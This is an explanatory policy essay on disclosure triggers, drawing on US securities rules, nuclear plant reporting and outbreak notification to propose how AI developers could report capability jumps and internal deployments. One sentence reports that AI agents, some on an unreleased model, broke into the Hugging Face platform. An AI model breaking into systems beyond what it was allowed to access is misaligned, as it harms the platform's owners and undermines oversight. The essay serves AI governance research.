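# Disclosure triggers in finance, nuclear safety and public health as models for AI

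## What is a disclosure trigger, and why look outside AI for one?

A disclosure trigger is a rule that requires someone to report a defined event or finding. Securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important events. Nuclear regulators require plant operators to report faults, and an international agreement requires states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of certain outbreaks. In each case, the party that must report learns early about something that matters to other people, and may prefer to keep quiet for a while.

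Developers of advanced AI are now in that position. A company trains a model, tests it, and finds that it can do something important that earlier models could not. A large or unexpected increase in what models can do is a capability jump. At first, only some researchers and managers know about it, and whether a government or the public finds out depends mostly on them.

In one such case, in early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had publicly warned about the discoveries three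 days before the statement, without specifying which cryptographic systems they affected. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that they reported the weaknesses promptly. Outsiders cannot check whether the reporting was prompt, because the companies date the discoveries only to "recent months" and are withholding the exact timelines. The statement cites no rule that set a threshold or a deadline.

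### The information gap

For most of the AI industry's short history, outsiders learned about models largely because companies released them. Once a model is on the market, anyone can try it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors among the signals that follow. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, produces none of them. The paper calls the result circular, since regulators need information to oversee these systems and only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

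Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced skills relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes an earlier case, in which OpenAI launched GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 but for months held back another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition.

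A disclosure duty that starts at release would never apply to a model that its developer decides not to release, and some models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and reported a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal deployment only. Part of what they describe is visible from outside, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

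Kwon and Casper give two reasons why an AI model may concern the public even if only its developer can use it. Companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as access to private code or the ability to launch training runs. They also use these models to build the next ones, so choices that outsiders can't examine shape the models the public eventually gets.

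Time is a further reason, as the cryptography case shows. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so others may find the same weaknesses. Replacing encryption is slow. The two companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to newer standards several years from now, but have brought that forward to the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Every month of notice therefore helps the people who have to replace the encryption. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting AI abilities that can serve both attack and defence, similarly reasons that defenders should learn of a capability privately, and as long as possible before the public does.

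### The six parts of a trigger

Suppose a nursery has a rule that if a child's temperature reaches 38°C, the member of staff who took it must phone a parent within thirty minutes and give the reading, the time and any other symptoms. Staff who fail to phone get a formal warning. This rule is a complete disclosure trigger, and it has six parts.

A disclosure trigger begins with an event. Here the event is a thermometer reading, which two people can check and agree on. Few fields have events this clear. In US rules on cyber incidents, the threshold may be a "serious impact", a "substantial loss" or a "disruption", and under some rules the mere possibility of an adverse effect is enough, according to Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023). The wording for AI capabilities is no more precise. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated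 Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* independently complained that existing definitions were too vague.

Somebody also has to judge whether the triggering event has happened. Who judges matters much more when the trigger is a phrase like "serious impact" than when it is a temperature reading, because whoever applies the phrase in effect sets the threshold. In AI, that is normally the developer, which holds the test results and also has something to lose by reporting them.

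The clock is the time allowed for a report and the moment from which that time runs. The nursery's thirty minutes run from the temperature reading, not from the start of the fever, which nobody observed. If the nursery never takes temperatures, the clock never starts. In the US cyber rules that Skadden describes, agencies concerned with national or economic security typically want reports within hours or days, while consumer protection and privacy rules allow between a week and two months from discovery. For AI, the moment of discovery is hard to identify. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, raises the possibility that developers skip systematic testing of internal systems and learn what those systems can do only by using them. An ability could then be in daily use before anyone records it as a finding.

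The rule also specifies who must be told. The nursery phones only the child's own parent. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, say that any government body receiving reports from AI developers must be able to keep secrets, understand the material, and act on it impartially. They would share commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models only with government, but would also share information about risks with other participating developers and independent experts.

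What a report must contain depends on how soon it is due. A thirty-minute deadline is reasonable for the nursery because staff have to report only a reading and a few symptoms. It would be absurd if they also had to attach a doctor's diagnosis. A rule can also ask for a little information at first and more later. The Financial Stability Board, or FSB (2023), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, recommends such phased reporting for cyber incidents at financial firms.

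The last element is the consequence of not reporting, in this case the formal warning. Without a consequence, reporting is in effect voluntary, and voluntary reporting can have perverse effects. Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

### Incident reports and capability notifications

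Now suppose a member of staff at the same nursery notices that a three-year-old has learned to open the latch on the garden gate. Nothing has gone wrong, but every adult in the building needs to know before the next playtime. If the child gets out into the road, staff will be reporting an incident rather than a risk.

That report would be an incident report, a report that something has gone wrong, with or without harm. The news about the latch corresponds to a capability notification, a report that an AI system can now do something significant, whether or not harm has occurred. The cryptography findings also fit this second category, because they came from companies testing what their models could do in cryptography. Some events call for both kinds of report, as when OpenAI agents, some of them running on an unreleased model, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

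Kolt and colleagues already separate the two, listing concrete harms and safety incidents, including near misses, under one entry and evidence of dangerous capabilities under another. Official definitions mostly cover only the incidents, and often only some of those. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy-oriented definitions of an AI incident depend on harm having occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. It would probably still leave out the cryptography findings, since nothing came close to hurting anyone.

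Arnold and Llerena object to rules of this kind, including the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which tie most reporting duties to actual harm. They argue that a report due only after a disaster adds little to what the government and the public will already know. They also object to rules under which a developer must first establish that an incident shows increased risk, because the developer would then need the information that reporting should produce. They propose widening incident reporting to cover anything likely to change the understanding of risk, including signs of advanced ability in biology or cyber operations.

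The objection is a good one, but the remedy may group incidents and capabilities too closely. An incident usually has a date, so a rule can start the disclosure period when something breaks. A capability tends to develop gradually, as when a model succeeds once in fifty attempts, then with expert help, then reliably and alone. A rule for capabilities therefore has to set a threshold somewhere in that progression. Kwon and Casper add that developers can modify internal systems continuously, without the fixed versions that a public release imposes.

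### Sensitivity and specificity

Wherever that point lies, the rule will miss some events that should be reported and include some that should not. The standard measures are sensitivity, the share of reportable events that a test catches, and specificity, the share of non-reportable events that it correctly leaves out.

Suppose AI developers make 1,020 findings in a year about what their models can do. Twenty are significant, meaning that a well-informed government would want to know about them, and the other 1,000 are not. The table shows the results of three possible thresholds.

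| Threshold | Significant findings reported (of 20) | Sensitivity | Other findings reported (of 1,000) | Specificity | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 95% | 300 | 70% | 319 |
| Middle | 16 | 80% | 50 | 95% | 66 |
| High | 8 | 40% | 10 | 99% | 18 |

With the low threshold, the government hears of nearly everything that matters, but its staff must read every report and only about one in seventeen is worth their attention. The high threshold cuts the workload to eighteen reports, but the government misses twelve significant findings. These are likely to include early signs, such as the one success in fifty, because a high threshold screens out weak and uncertain results. The government then loses much of its time to prepare before an ability is strong enough to be reported.

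Needless reports are a bigger problem when significant findings are rare. If only two of the findings were significant instead of twenty, the low threshold would still generate around 300 needless reports. Even with a specificity that sounds respectable, a threshold can produce more false alarms than a small office can handle when the events it is meant to detect are rare, as capability jumps presumably are.

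*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* cites the CyberTipline, which handles reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, as an example of the problems over-reporting can cause for a recipient. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises designers of reporting systems to weigh the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them. A recipient with more analysts can handle the extra reports that a lower threshold brings, so the right threshold depends partly on the recipient's budget.

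Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better test or a clearer definition. A vague definition can increase both. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that some companies will then report too much, to avoid liability for staying silent, while others will report too little because they fear that the legal protections for reporting won't cover their reports.

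### Three fields with longer experience

Disclosure triggers have little history in AI. Sidhu and colleagues note that in 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development still called "AI incident" an "emerging term". Officials in securities regulation, nuclear safety and public health have had decades to set thresholds, discover that they were wrong and revise them.

Securities law protects investors by requiring the companies that sell them shares to report good news as well as bad. Covering good news is unusual in a reporting system, and it is close to what is needed for notifications about AI capabilities. Like an AI developer, a listed company usually learns the news first and may have commercial reasons to delay reporting it.

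Nuclear reporting protects the public, especially people who live near a plant. Operators report to a national regulator, and many of the events they report hurt nobody, such as the failure of a backup pump that was not needed that day. The field therefore has long experience in treating harmless events as warnings and grading their severity.

Outbreak notification protects countries from diseases that begin elsewhere. National governments report outbreaks to the WHO, often before anyone has identified the disease, and may lose trade and tourism by doing so. An AI developer with a surprising test result faces a similar choice. The evidence is incomplete, and reporting it may hurt the developer while mostly benefiting others.

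## When must a listed company tell investors about an event?

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, keeps a list of events that listed companies must report within days. Federal law contains no general duty to publish important news as it happens, so a company may lawfully withhold many things its investors would want to know. When it does speak, it must not mislead them.

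### Silence and half-truths

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that rented out storage tanks, some for a heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, decided to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss how the cap might affect demand for its tanks. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%.

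Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that leaving out the sulphur cap was fraud under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. Moab relied on Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to discuss known trends and uncertainties in their regular reports. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue covers half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out, but not pure omissions. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* recounts that the Court defined a pure omission as saying nothing, in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. In the opinion's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake commits a pure omission if he doesn't mention it to his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says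 he had dessert.

Item 303 remains binding after this decision. Justice Sotomayor's opinion leaves the SEC free to prosecute companies that break its disclosure rules, and investors can still sue when an omission makes something the company did say misleading. But investors can't sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over silence alone, so it is largely up to the SEC to punish a company that had a duty to speak and said nothing.

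Other rules limit a company's freedom to stay silent. Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), a company that gives important unpublished information to market professionals must generally give it to the public at the same time. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also tell their listed companies to release important news promptly, but courts have generally not let investors sue over violations of these exchange rules.

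### The list on Form 8-K

US listed companies use Form 8-K to report specified events between their quarterly and annual reports. Most 8-Ks are due within four business days of the event, according to *How to Read an 8-K*, a guide from the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy. The form lists each type of event as a numbered item. Some items have a bright line, so anyone with the facts can tell whether the event has happened, while others depend on a judgement about how much the event matters.

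| Item | Event | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | A bankruptcy or receivership filing | Nothing |
| 4.01 | The auditor resigns or the company dismisses it | Nothing |
| 3.02 | Private share sales above 1% of the shares of that class (5% for smaller companies) | Nothing beyond the arithmetic |
| 1.01 | A major agreement outside the ordinary course of business | Whether the agreement is ordinary, and whether it is material |
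| 2.04 | A default that makes a debt due early | Whether the consequences are material |
| 2.06 | A write-down of an asset | Whether the write-down is material |

In the guide's example, a retailer that already has a chain of shops does not have to report signing a lease for one more, because the lease is ordinary business. A company does have to report a five-year bank loan if the loan is material to it.

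Even a bright-line rule needs interpretation, and the SEC (2017) publishes its staff's answers to questions about the form. Many of them specify when the deadline starts to run. When a director gives notice of resignation, the four days run from the notice, even if it is spoken or the resignation is conditional. When a business partner gives 180 days' notice that it is ending a material contract, the company must report the notice, even if the company is still negotiating and sincerely believes the contract will survive. In both cases the staff chose an event that both parties can date, regardless of what the company expected to happen afterward.

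Another of these answers shows that a list of dated events works badly for anything that becomes important slowly. If a company signs a minor agreement that becomes material a year later, it does not have to file a Form 8-K, because the reportable event was the signing and the agreement was not material then. Investors learn of it in the next regular report.

The present Form 8-K dates largely from 2004. Two years earlier, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which called for disclosure "on a rapid and current basis". Before 2004, companies had to report eight kinds of event, within either five business days or fifteen calendar days. The SEC added ten more and cut the deadline to four business days for nearly all of them. It had first proposed two days, but companies objected. Its staff looked at about 68,000 earlier reports and found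 that companies had already filed roughly 74% of them within four business days. The SEC expected the changes to produce five extra reports per company each year, or 59,000 across the 11,800 companies then filing.

The release also sets lighter consequences for missing a vague trigger than a clear one. The SEC identified seven items that may require managers to make "rapid materiality and similar judgments", including material agreements and write-downs. A company that misses the deadline for one of these does not commit fraud under Rule 10b-5 by that failure alone, as long as it discloses the event in its next regular report. It also keeps its access to a shorter form for selling new securities, which it would lose for a year after filing late on a clear-cut item such as a change of auditor. The SEC can still act against the late filing. This seems fair, since misjudging the importance of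 a contract is more forgivable than failing to report an auditor's resignation.

### What counts as material

Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court settled the wording of this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* in 1976. TSC's shareholders had voted on selling the company to National Industries, which already owned about a third of the voting shares. A shareholder complained that the documents sent out before the vote omitted facts about National's influence over TSC. The lower court had used a broader test, under which a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important.

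The Supreme Court found "might" too weak a standard, reasoning that managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivial information. It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. In the Court's alternative wording, the fact must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. In the previous section's terms, the Court gave up some sensitivity to gain specificity. Under the "total mix" wording, whether a fact meets the test also depends on what investors already know, so a fact that every newspaper has printed adds little, however important it is.

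An event's materiality depends only on how important it is to investors. If a very large company's factory poisons a village well and the cost of putting it right is tiny next to the company's profits, the event may not be material, however terrible it is. It would become material if it threatened the company's reputation or its licence to operate.

TSC's shareholders were voting on a sale that had already been negotiated. Materiality is harder to judge when the event may never happen, as in the US Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Combustion Engineering wanted to buy Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, then announced the merger in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold between the first denial and the announcement sued because they had missed the higher merger price.

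Basic's defence relied on a rule, adopted by some lower courts, that merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed on the price and structure of the deal. Basic's denials came before that point. The Supreme Court rejected this "agreement-in-principle" test and held that the materiality of a possible merger depends on how probable the deal is and how significant it would be to the company.

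Under the opinion, evidence of probability includes board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between the people in charge. Evidence of magnitude includes the size of the two companies and how far the offer might exceed the market price. Being bought is about the most important event that can happen to a small company, so talks may be material while the outcome is still very uncertain.

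Basic's supporters had argued that deals need secrecy and that investors might mistake early news of tentative talks for a finished agreement. The Court thought investors could understand that talks sometimes fail. It answered the secrecy argument by separating whether a fact is material from whether the company has a duty to reveal it. Basic could have said "no comment", which the Court treated as equivalent to silence. Basic lost the argument over materiality, but the case arose only because it had chosen to deny the talks.

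The idea of weighing probability against magnitude came from a 1968 appeals court decision about Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company. Its first drill core at a site in Ontario was remarkably rich in copper and zinc. One hole can't establish how much ore lies underground, so the company argued that the result was too preliminary to be material. The court disagreed, because the mine would be enormously valuable if the ore was there.

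### A small chance of a large loss

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion. Its lawyers learn of a lawsuit that has a 5% chance of succeeding and would cost the company $4 billion, or 40% of its value, if it did. In the same week, a warehouse fire destroys uninsured inventory worth $100 million, or 1% of the company's value.

Multiplying probability by magnitude gives an expected loss of $200 million for the lawsuit, twice the loss from the fire. By this measure, a company that reports the fire has even more reason to report the lawsuit. Many investors would consider the lawsuit more than twice as important, because they can easily absorb a 1% loss but can hardly absorb a 40% loss.

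The calculation depends heavily on the lawyers' estimate of the chance of losing the lawsuit. At 2.5%, the expected losses from the lawsuit and the fire would be equal, and at 1% the expected loss from the lawsuit would be less than half that from the fire. Nobody can estimate the chance of losing a novel lawsuit accurately enough to tell 1% from 5%. An executive who would rather not report can therefore get the desired answer by choosing a slightly lower estimate, perhaps without realizing it.

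*Basic* also does not require anyone to do this multiplication and compare the result with a fixed number, so an expected loss of 2% may be immaterial and a certain loss of 1% may be material. The fire, for example, might matter a great deal if it showed that managers had lied about having insurance.

Courts have repeatedly refused to set a numerical threshold for materiality. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a test of materiality that treats any one fact as always decisive will include too much or too little. It accepted that a bright-line rule is easier to follow, but did not think ease could justify withholding significant information from investors.

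In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court again refused to adopt a fixed threshold, this time one based on statistical significance. Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam, and doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. Matrixx argued that such reports could not be material until there were enough of them to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that doctors and drug regulators often act on weaker evidence and that investors may reasonably do so too. A handful of reports about a minor product might have been immaterial, but Zicam accounted for about 70% of Matrixx's sales.

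A numerical cut-off would also encourage manipulation. If the line were a 5% loss, companies would have a reason to value losses at 4.9%, or to divide one large problem into several smaller ones. Without a number, however, two honest companies can reach different answers from the same facts, and neither can be sure it is right until a court has ruled. Accountants use percentages as rules of thumb, but these do not settle the legal question.

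### The European general duty

Under Article 17(1) of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, a listed company must by default publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to have a significant effect on the share price if published. Information meets the last condition if a reasonable investor would be likely to use it when making an investment decision.

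That test is close to materiality, but it has a different legal effect. In the United States, a company can keep even a highly material fact private, because materiality matters only once a form, a rule or the company's own statement has created a duty to disclose. In the EU, holding inside information is enough to create that duty.

An EU company in Macquarie's position would not have had to announce the sulphur cap, which was already public. But if its managers had estimated that it would lose a specific, large share of its customers because of the cap, that estimate could well have been inside information. The company would then have needed to publish it quickly or have lawful grounds for waiting. Under US law, the dispute was instead about whether Item 303 applied and whether anything Macquarie had said was misleading without the missing facts.

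A general duty can cover events that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. The American list had no item for cyberattacks until it was amended in 2023, although companies had been suffering them for decades. But a US company can train its staff to recognise the events on the list. A European company has to keep judging whether anything it has learned would move the share price, and must disclose "as soon as possible" rather than within a set number of hours. The EU has had to soften the duty by letting companies delay disclosure in some circumstances, and since June 2026 they no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process such as a negotiation.

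Under Item 8.01 of the US list, "Other Events", a company may report any event not listed elsewhere that it believes is important. Reporting under this item is voluntary and has no deadline. The item became much more prominent once companies had to decide what to do about cyberattacks.

### Cyberattacks on the list

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident. The SEC adopted it in July 2023, and it took effect that December. It is useful for thinking about AI because it applies an old legal test, materiality, to technical events whose importance can take weeks to work out.

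The SEC had first tried a lighter approach: guidance, from its staff in 2011 and the Commission itself in 2018, on how the existing rules applied to cyber risks and attacks. Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC division that oversees company filings, wrote in *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2023) that disclosure had improved but remained inconsistent.

A company reporting under Item 1.05 must describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its actual or likely effects on the business. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, because attackers can read the filing. If it does not yet know some of the required facts, it must say so and file an amendment within four business days of learning them.

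Some people asked Gerding why the SEC had not chosen a clearer rule. He replied that some companies may experience attacks daily or more often. A rule covering every attack would give investors too many reports, most of them trivial. The SEC also rejected a financial threshold, because an attack may badly damage a company's reputation even if the financial loss is below the threshold. Its staff later repeated the SEC's reasons in published answers.

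Item 1.05 is unusual because its four business days run from the company's decision that an attack is material, not from the attack or its discovery. Suppose two companies each discover an intrusion on Monday 2 March 2026. One decides on Wednesday 4 March that it is material and must file by Tuesday 10 March. The other investigates for six weeks, decides on Wednesday 15 April that it is material, and must file by Tuesday 21 April. If both file on their deadlines, both comply with the rule, but the first company's investors hear eight days after the discovery and the second's hear after 50.

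Whether the slower company broke the law depends on a separate requirement to determine materiality "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the attack. The SEC originally proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" but relaxed the wording after companies commented. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* lists the SEC's examples of unreasonable delay. A board committee may not put off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather its members. A company may not rewrite its procedures to delay the decision, for instance by extending its deadlines for assessing an attack's severity.

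In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the gang's attack within four business days. The gang had misunderstood the deadline. The rule was not yet in force, and even if it had been, the four days would not have started with the attack.

SEC staff have since closed several ways of avoiding a report. In answers added to their guidance in June 2024, they explained that a company hit by ransomware, which locks or steals data until the victim pays, must still judge whether the attack was material even if it has paid and recovered its data. An attack is not immaterial just because the ransom was small or an insurer reimbursed it. A company that suffers a series of minor attacks must consider whether they are related and, if so, whether they are material together. These excuses were fairly predictable,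 and the staff addressed them after only about six months of experience with the rule.

### What companies filed

Item 1.05 did not require companies to report an attack before deciding it was material, but many at first did so and followed up later, according to Privacy + Security Academy's *Cybersecurity Preparedness in Light of the SEC Cybersecurity Rules* (2024). In February 2024, for example, UnitedHealth reported an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the US health system. In the filing, which PLI reproduces, the company stated that it had not determined that the attack was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. The attack disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the country, exposed data on about 190 million people and cost UnitedHealth around $3 billion in 2024.

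UnitedHealth's early filing warned investors well before anyone could have known those figures, but SEC staff disliked the practice. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024) encouraged companies to use a different item, such as Item 8.01, for attacks that they had judged immaterial or had not yet judged. In a passage quoted in Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions*, he argued that if every attack appears under Item 1.05, investors may mistake immaterial incidents for material ones, and vice versa.

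Companies shifted toward Item 8.01 after this advice. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed a new cyber incident on Form 8-K since April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. The law firm presents the guidance as a possible cause. Privacy + Security Academy also found that companies filed mainly under Item 8.01 after Gerding's statement.

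The count is hard to interpret beyond that. The 26 include both companies that had judged their attacks immaterial and companies that had not yet decided. The count omits companies that were attacked and filed nothing. Several thousand companies are listed in the United States, so 41 is a small number, but that could be because material attacks are rare or because companies are reluctant to call them material.

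The vendor guide *Cybersecurity Incidents* describes one 2026 filing of each type. Upbound Group reported incidents under Item 8.01, stating that they were not material on the facts it had, and said it would reassess them under Item 1.05 if that changed. River Financial filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June and amended the filing three times as it learned more.

Item 8.01 lets companies give provisional notice, an early report on incomplete information that they can correct later. Gerding's guidance kept that option and made filings under the mandatory item more informative. But provisional notice is now entirely voluntary, so a company unsure about an attack can file under Item 8.01 or wait. Investors can't tell a company that is waiting from one that has nothing to report.

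### Enforcement and the campaign for repeal

The best-known SEC cases about cyberattacks concern statements companies made before Item 1.05 existed. Several arose from the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russian intelligence got into customers' systems by hiding malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' widely used network software.

In October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four SolarWinds customers over their disclosures about cyberattacks. Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. Unisys had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that hackers had already broken in and taken gigabytes of data. Avaya had told investors that the intruder accessed a limited number of emails, but it knew the intruder had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Two of the SEC's five commissioners,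 Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, accusing their colleagues of judging the companies with hindsight and of punishing victims of crime over details that investors would not have found important.

In December 2024 the bank Flagstar agreed to pay $3.55 million over how it had described a different attack, in late 2021, to investors. After that attack had disrupted its network and exposed the personal data of about 1.5 million people, Flagstar warned investors that an attack might compromise customers' information. Like the four technology companies, it settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

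In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds itself and the company's head of security. A federal judge threw out most of the claims in July 2024, including those about the company's Form 8-K filings after the attack. The judge let the SEC continue with its claim that a security statement on SolarWinds' website had misled investors, but the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

All of these companies got into trouble over what they had said. The SEC can attack a vague or falsely hypothetical statement relatively easily by comparing it with what the company knew at the time. It is harder to prove that a company took too long to decide that something was material, and the SEC has made it harder still. JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity* reports that a late filing under Item 1.05 does not in itself count as fraud under Rule 10b-5. The SEC declined to add special protection for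 slow decisions about materiality, but its reason was that companies can show good faith by following their normal internal practices.

The rule's political support has also weakened. Peirce and Uyeda opposed the rule when the SEC adopted it. Republican appointees now form a majority of the Commission, and Paul Atkins became its chair in April 2025. An analysis on LexBlog lists these changes among the reasons the rule's future is uncertain. Banking groups have filed a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* asking the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. They argue that public reports on an attack still in progress can help the attackers and undermine confidential reporting to the government.

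Five trade associations repeated the request in April 2026. They want the SEC to rescind the item or else narrow it considerably, and to protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cyber incidents (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026). In the letter itself, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they also ask for matching changes to the rules for foreign companies listed in the United States. The SEC proposed large changes to its disclosure rules on 13 November 2026, but these concern executive and director pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

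### Should a company start its own clock?

It makes sense to count the four days from the company's decision. On the first day of an attack, its security staff may know only that a server is behaving oddly. They may need weeks to find out what the intruder copied, and until then nobody can say whether investors should care. If the four days ran from discovery, the company would have to guess, and a cautious one would report nearly every intrusion and get some of those reports wrong.

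Gerding stressed that a company may alert the government and similar companies at any time, including immediately after it discovers an attack, as long as this does not unreasonably delay its decision on whether the attack is material. Asking the Department of Justice for advice does not start the countdown to the filing deadline. The people best able to respond can therefore hear about an attack long before shareholders do, although Item 1.05 does not require the company to alert the government or other companies.

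However, the company has a strong interest in the outcome and controls the process that determines when its deadline begins. Outsiders can see the filing date but usually not when managers first had enough information to decide, so a regulator can test for unreasonable delay only by investigating and reading internal records. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay are also aimed at companies that change their normal procedures to stall, so a company whose procedures were already slow before the attack may be able to cite them as evidence of good faith.

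Item 2.03 of Form 8-K already handles late knowledge in another way. It covers certain debts that a company may have to pay because of deals between other parties, which the company might not hear about at once. The company has four business days to report such a debt, counted from when an executive officer learns of it or from the fourth business day after it arises, whichever comes first. It therefore has at most eight business days after the debt arises, even if no executive officer knows of it. When asked how a company could disclose something it didn't know about, SEC staff replied that companies must maintain procedures that bring such information to light in time.

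An outer limit of this kind would need adjusting for cyberattacks. A debt begins on a particular day, but an intruder may go unnoticed for months, so the limit would have to run from discovery. Some companies would also reach the limit before they knew whether the attack was material. The rule could require them to say so under a separate item, so that investors would not mistake an undecided case for a material one. UnitedHealth's first filing on Change Healthcare was this type of report, and investors received it while the company was still working out what had happened.

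## How does nuclear safety decide what to report and how to grade it?

The best-known part of nuclear reporting is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which rates events from 0 to 7. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) manages the scale, whose purpose is to explain events to the public. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), sharing events and their ratings is "not a formal reporting system", and countries take part voluntarily.

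National law requires plant operators to tell their regulator when certain things go wrong, and a treaty requires governments to warn each other about accidents whose effects could cross a border. These duties are separate from INES. If the emergency pumps fail at an American plant, the staff must work out within hours whether federal rules require them to call the regulator, and they can do so without knowing how the event would score on INES.

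### What US plants must report

US nuclear plant operators report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses them. The federal rule *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* lists the events they must report by phone and the deadline for each. A companion rule requires a written report later.

| Deadline | Examples of what the plant must report |
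|---|---|
| One hour | The declaration of an emergency; a departure from the plant's operating limits that staff made in an emergency to protect the public |
| Four hours | A shutdown that the operating limits require; an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor; a safety event about which the plant plans a news release |
| Eight hours | Serious damage to the plant's main safety barriers; a fault that could have disabled a vital safety function; the transfer of a radioactively contaminated person to a hospital |
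| 60 days | A written account of the event, its causes and the plant's remedy |

Many of these triggers are clear yes-or-no events, such as a reactor shutdown, much like an auditor's resignation on Form 8-K. The news release item is especially simple, because a plant that decides to inform the public must also inform the regulator. The NRC gives two purposes for immediate reports, which are to let it act quickly if it needs to and to give it accurate information when the public is worried. The news release item serves the second purpose.

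Other items require engineering judgement. A plant has eight hours to report that it is in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly reduces safety. Regulators license a plant partly on an analysis of what could go wrong and how its equipment would respond, and an unanalysed condition is one the analysis does not cover. This item is the closest on the list to a capability jump in AI, because the plant differs from what its engineers thought they were running, even if nothing has broken.

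The list also has exclusions to keep out trivial faults. One eight-hour item covers faults that could have stopped the plant from shutting down safely, removing heat, containing radioactive material or limiting an accident. A single failed component does not count if a working duplicate was available. The fault must also still exist when staff discover it. If it has already been repaired by then, they do not have to phone under this item, although they may still have to write a report.

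For events short of an emergency, the reporting deadline generally runs from the event. But operators must also report events they discover up to three years later, and for those the deadline can in practice run only from discovery, as with a cyberattack that nobody notices at first.

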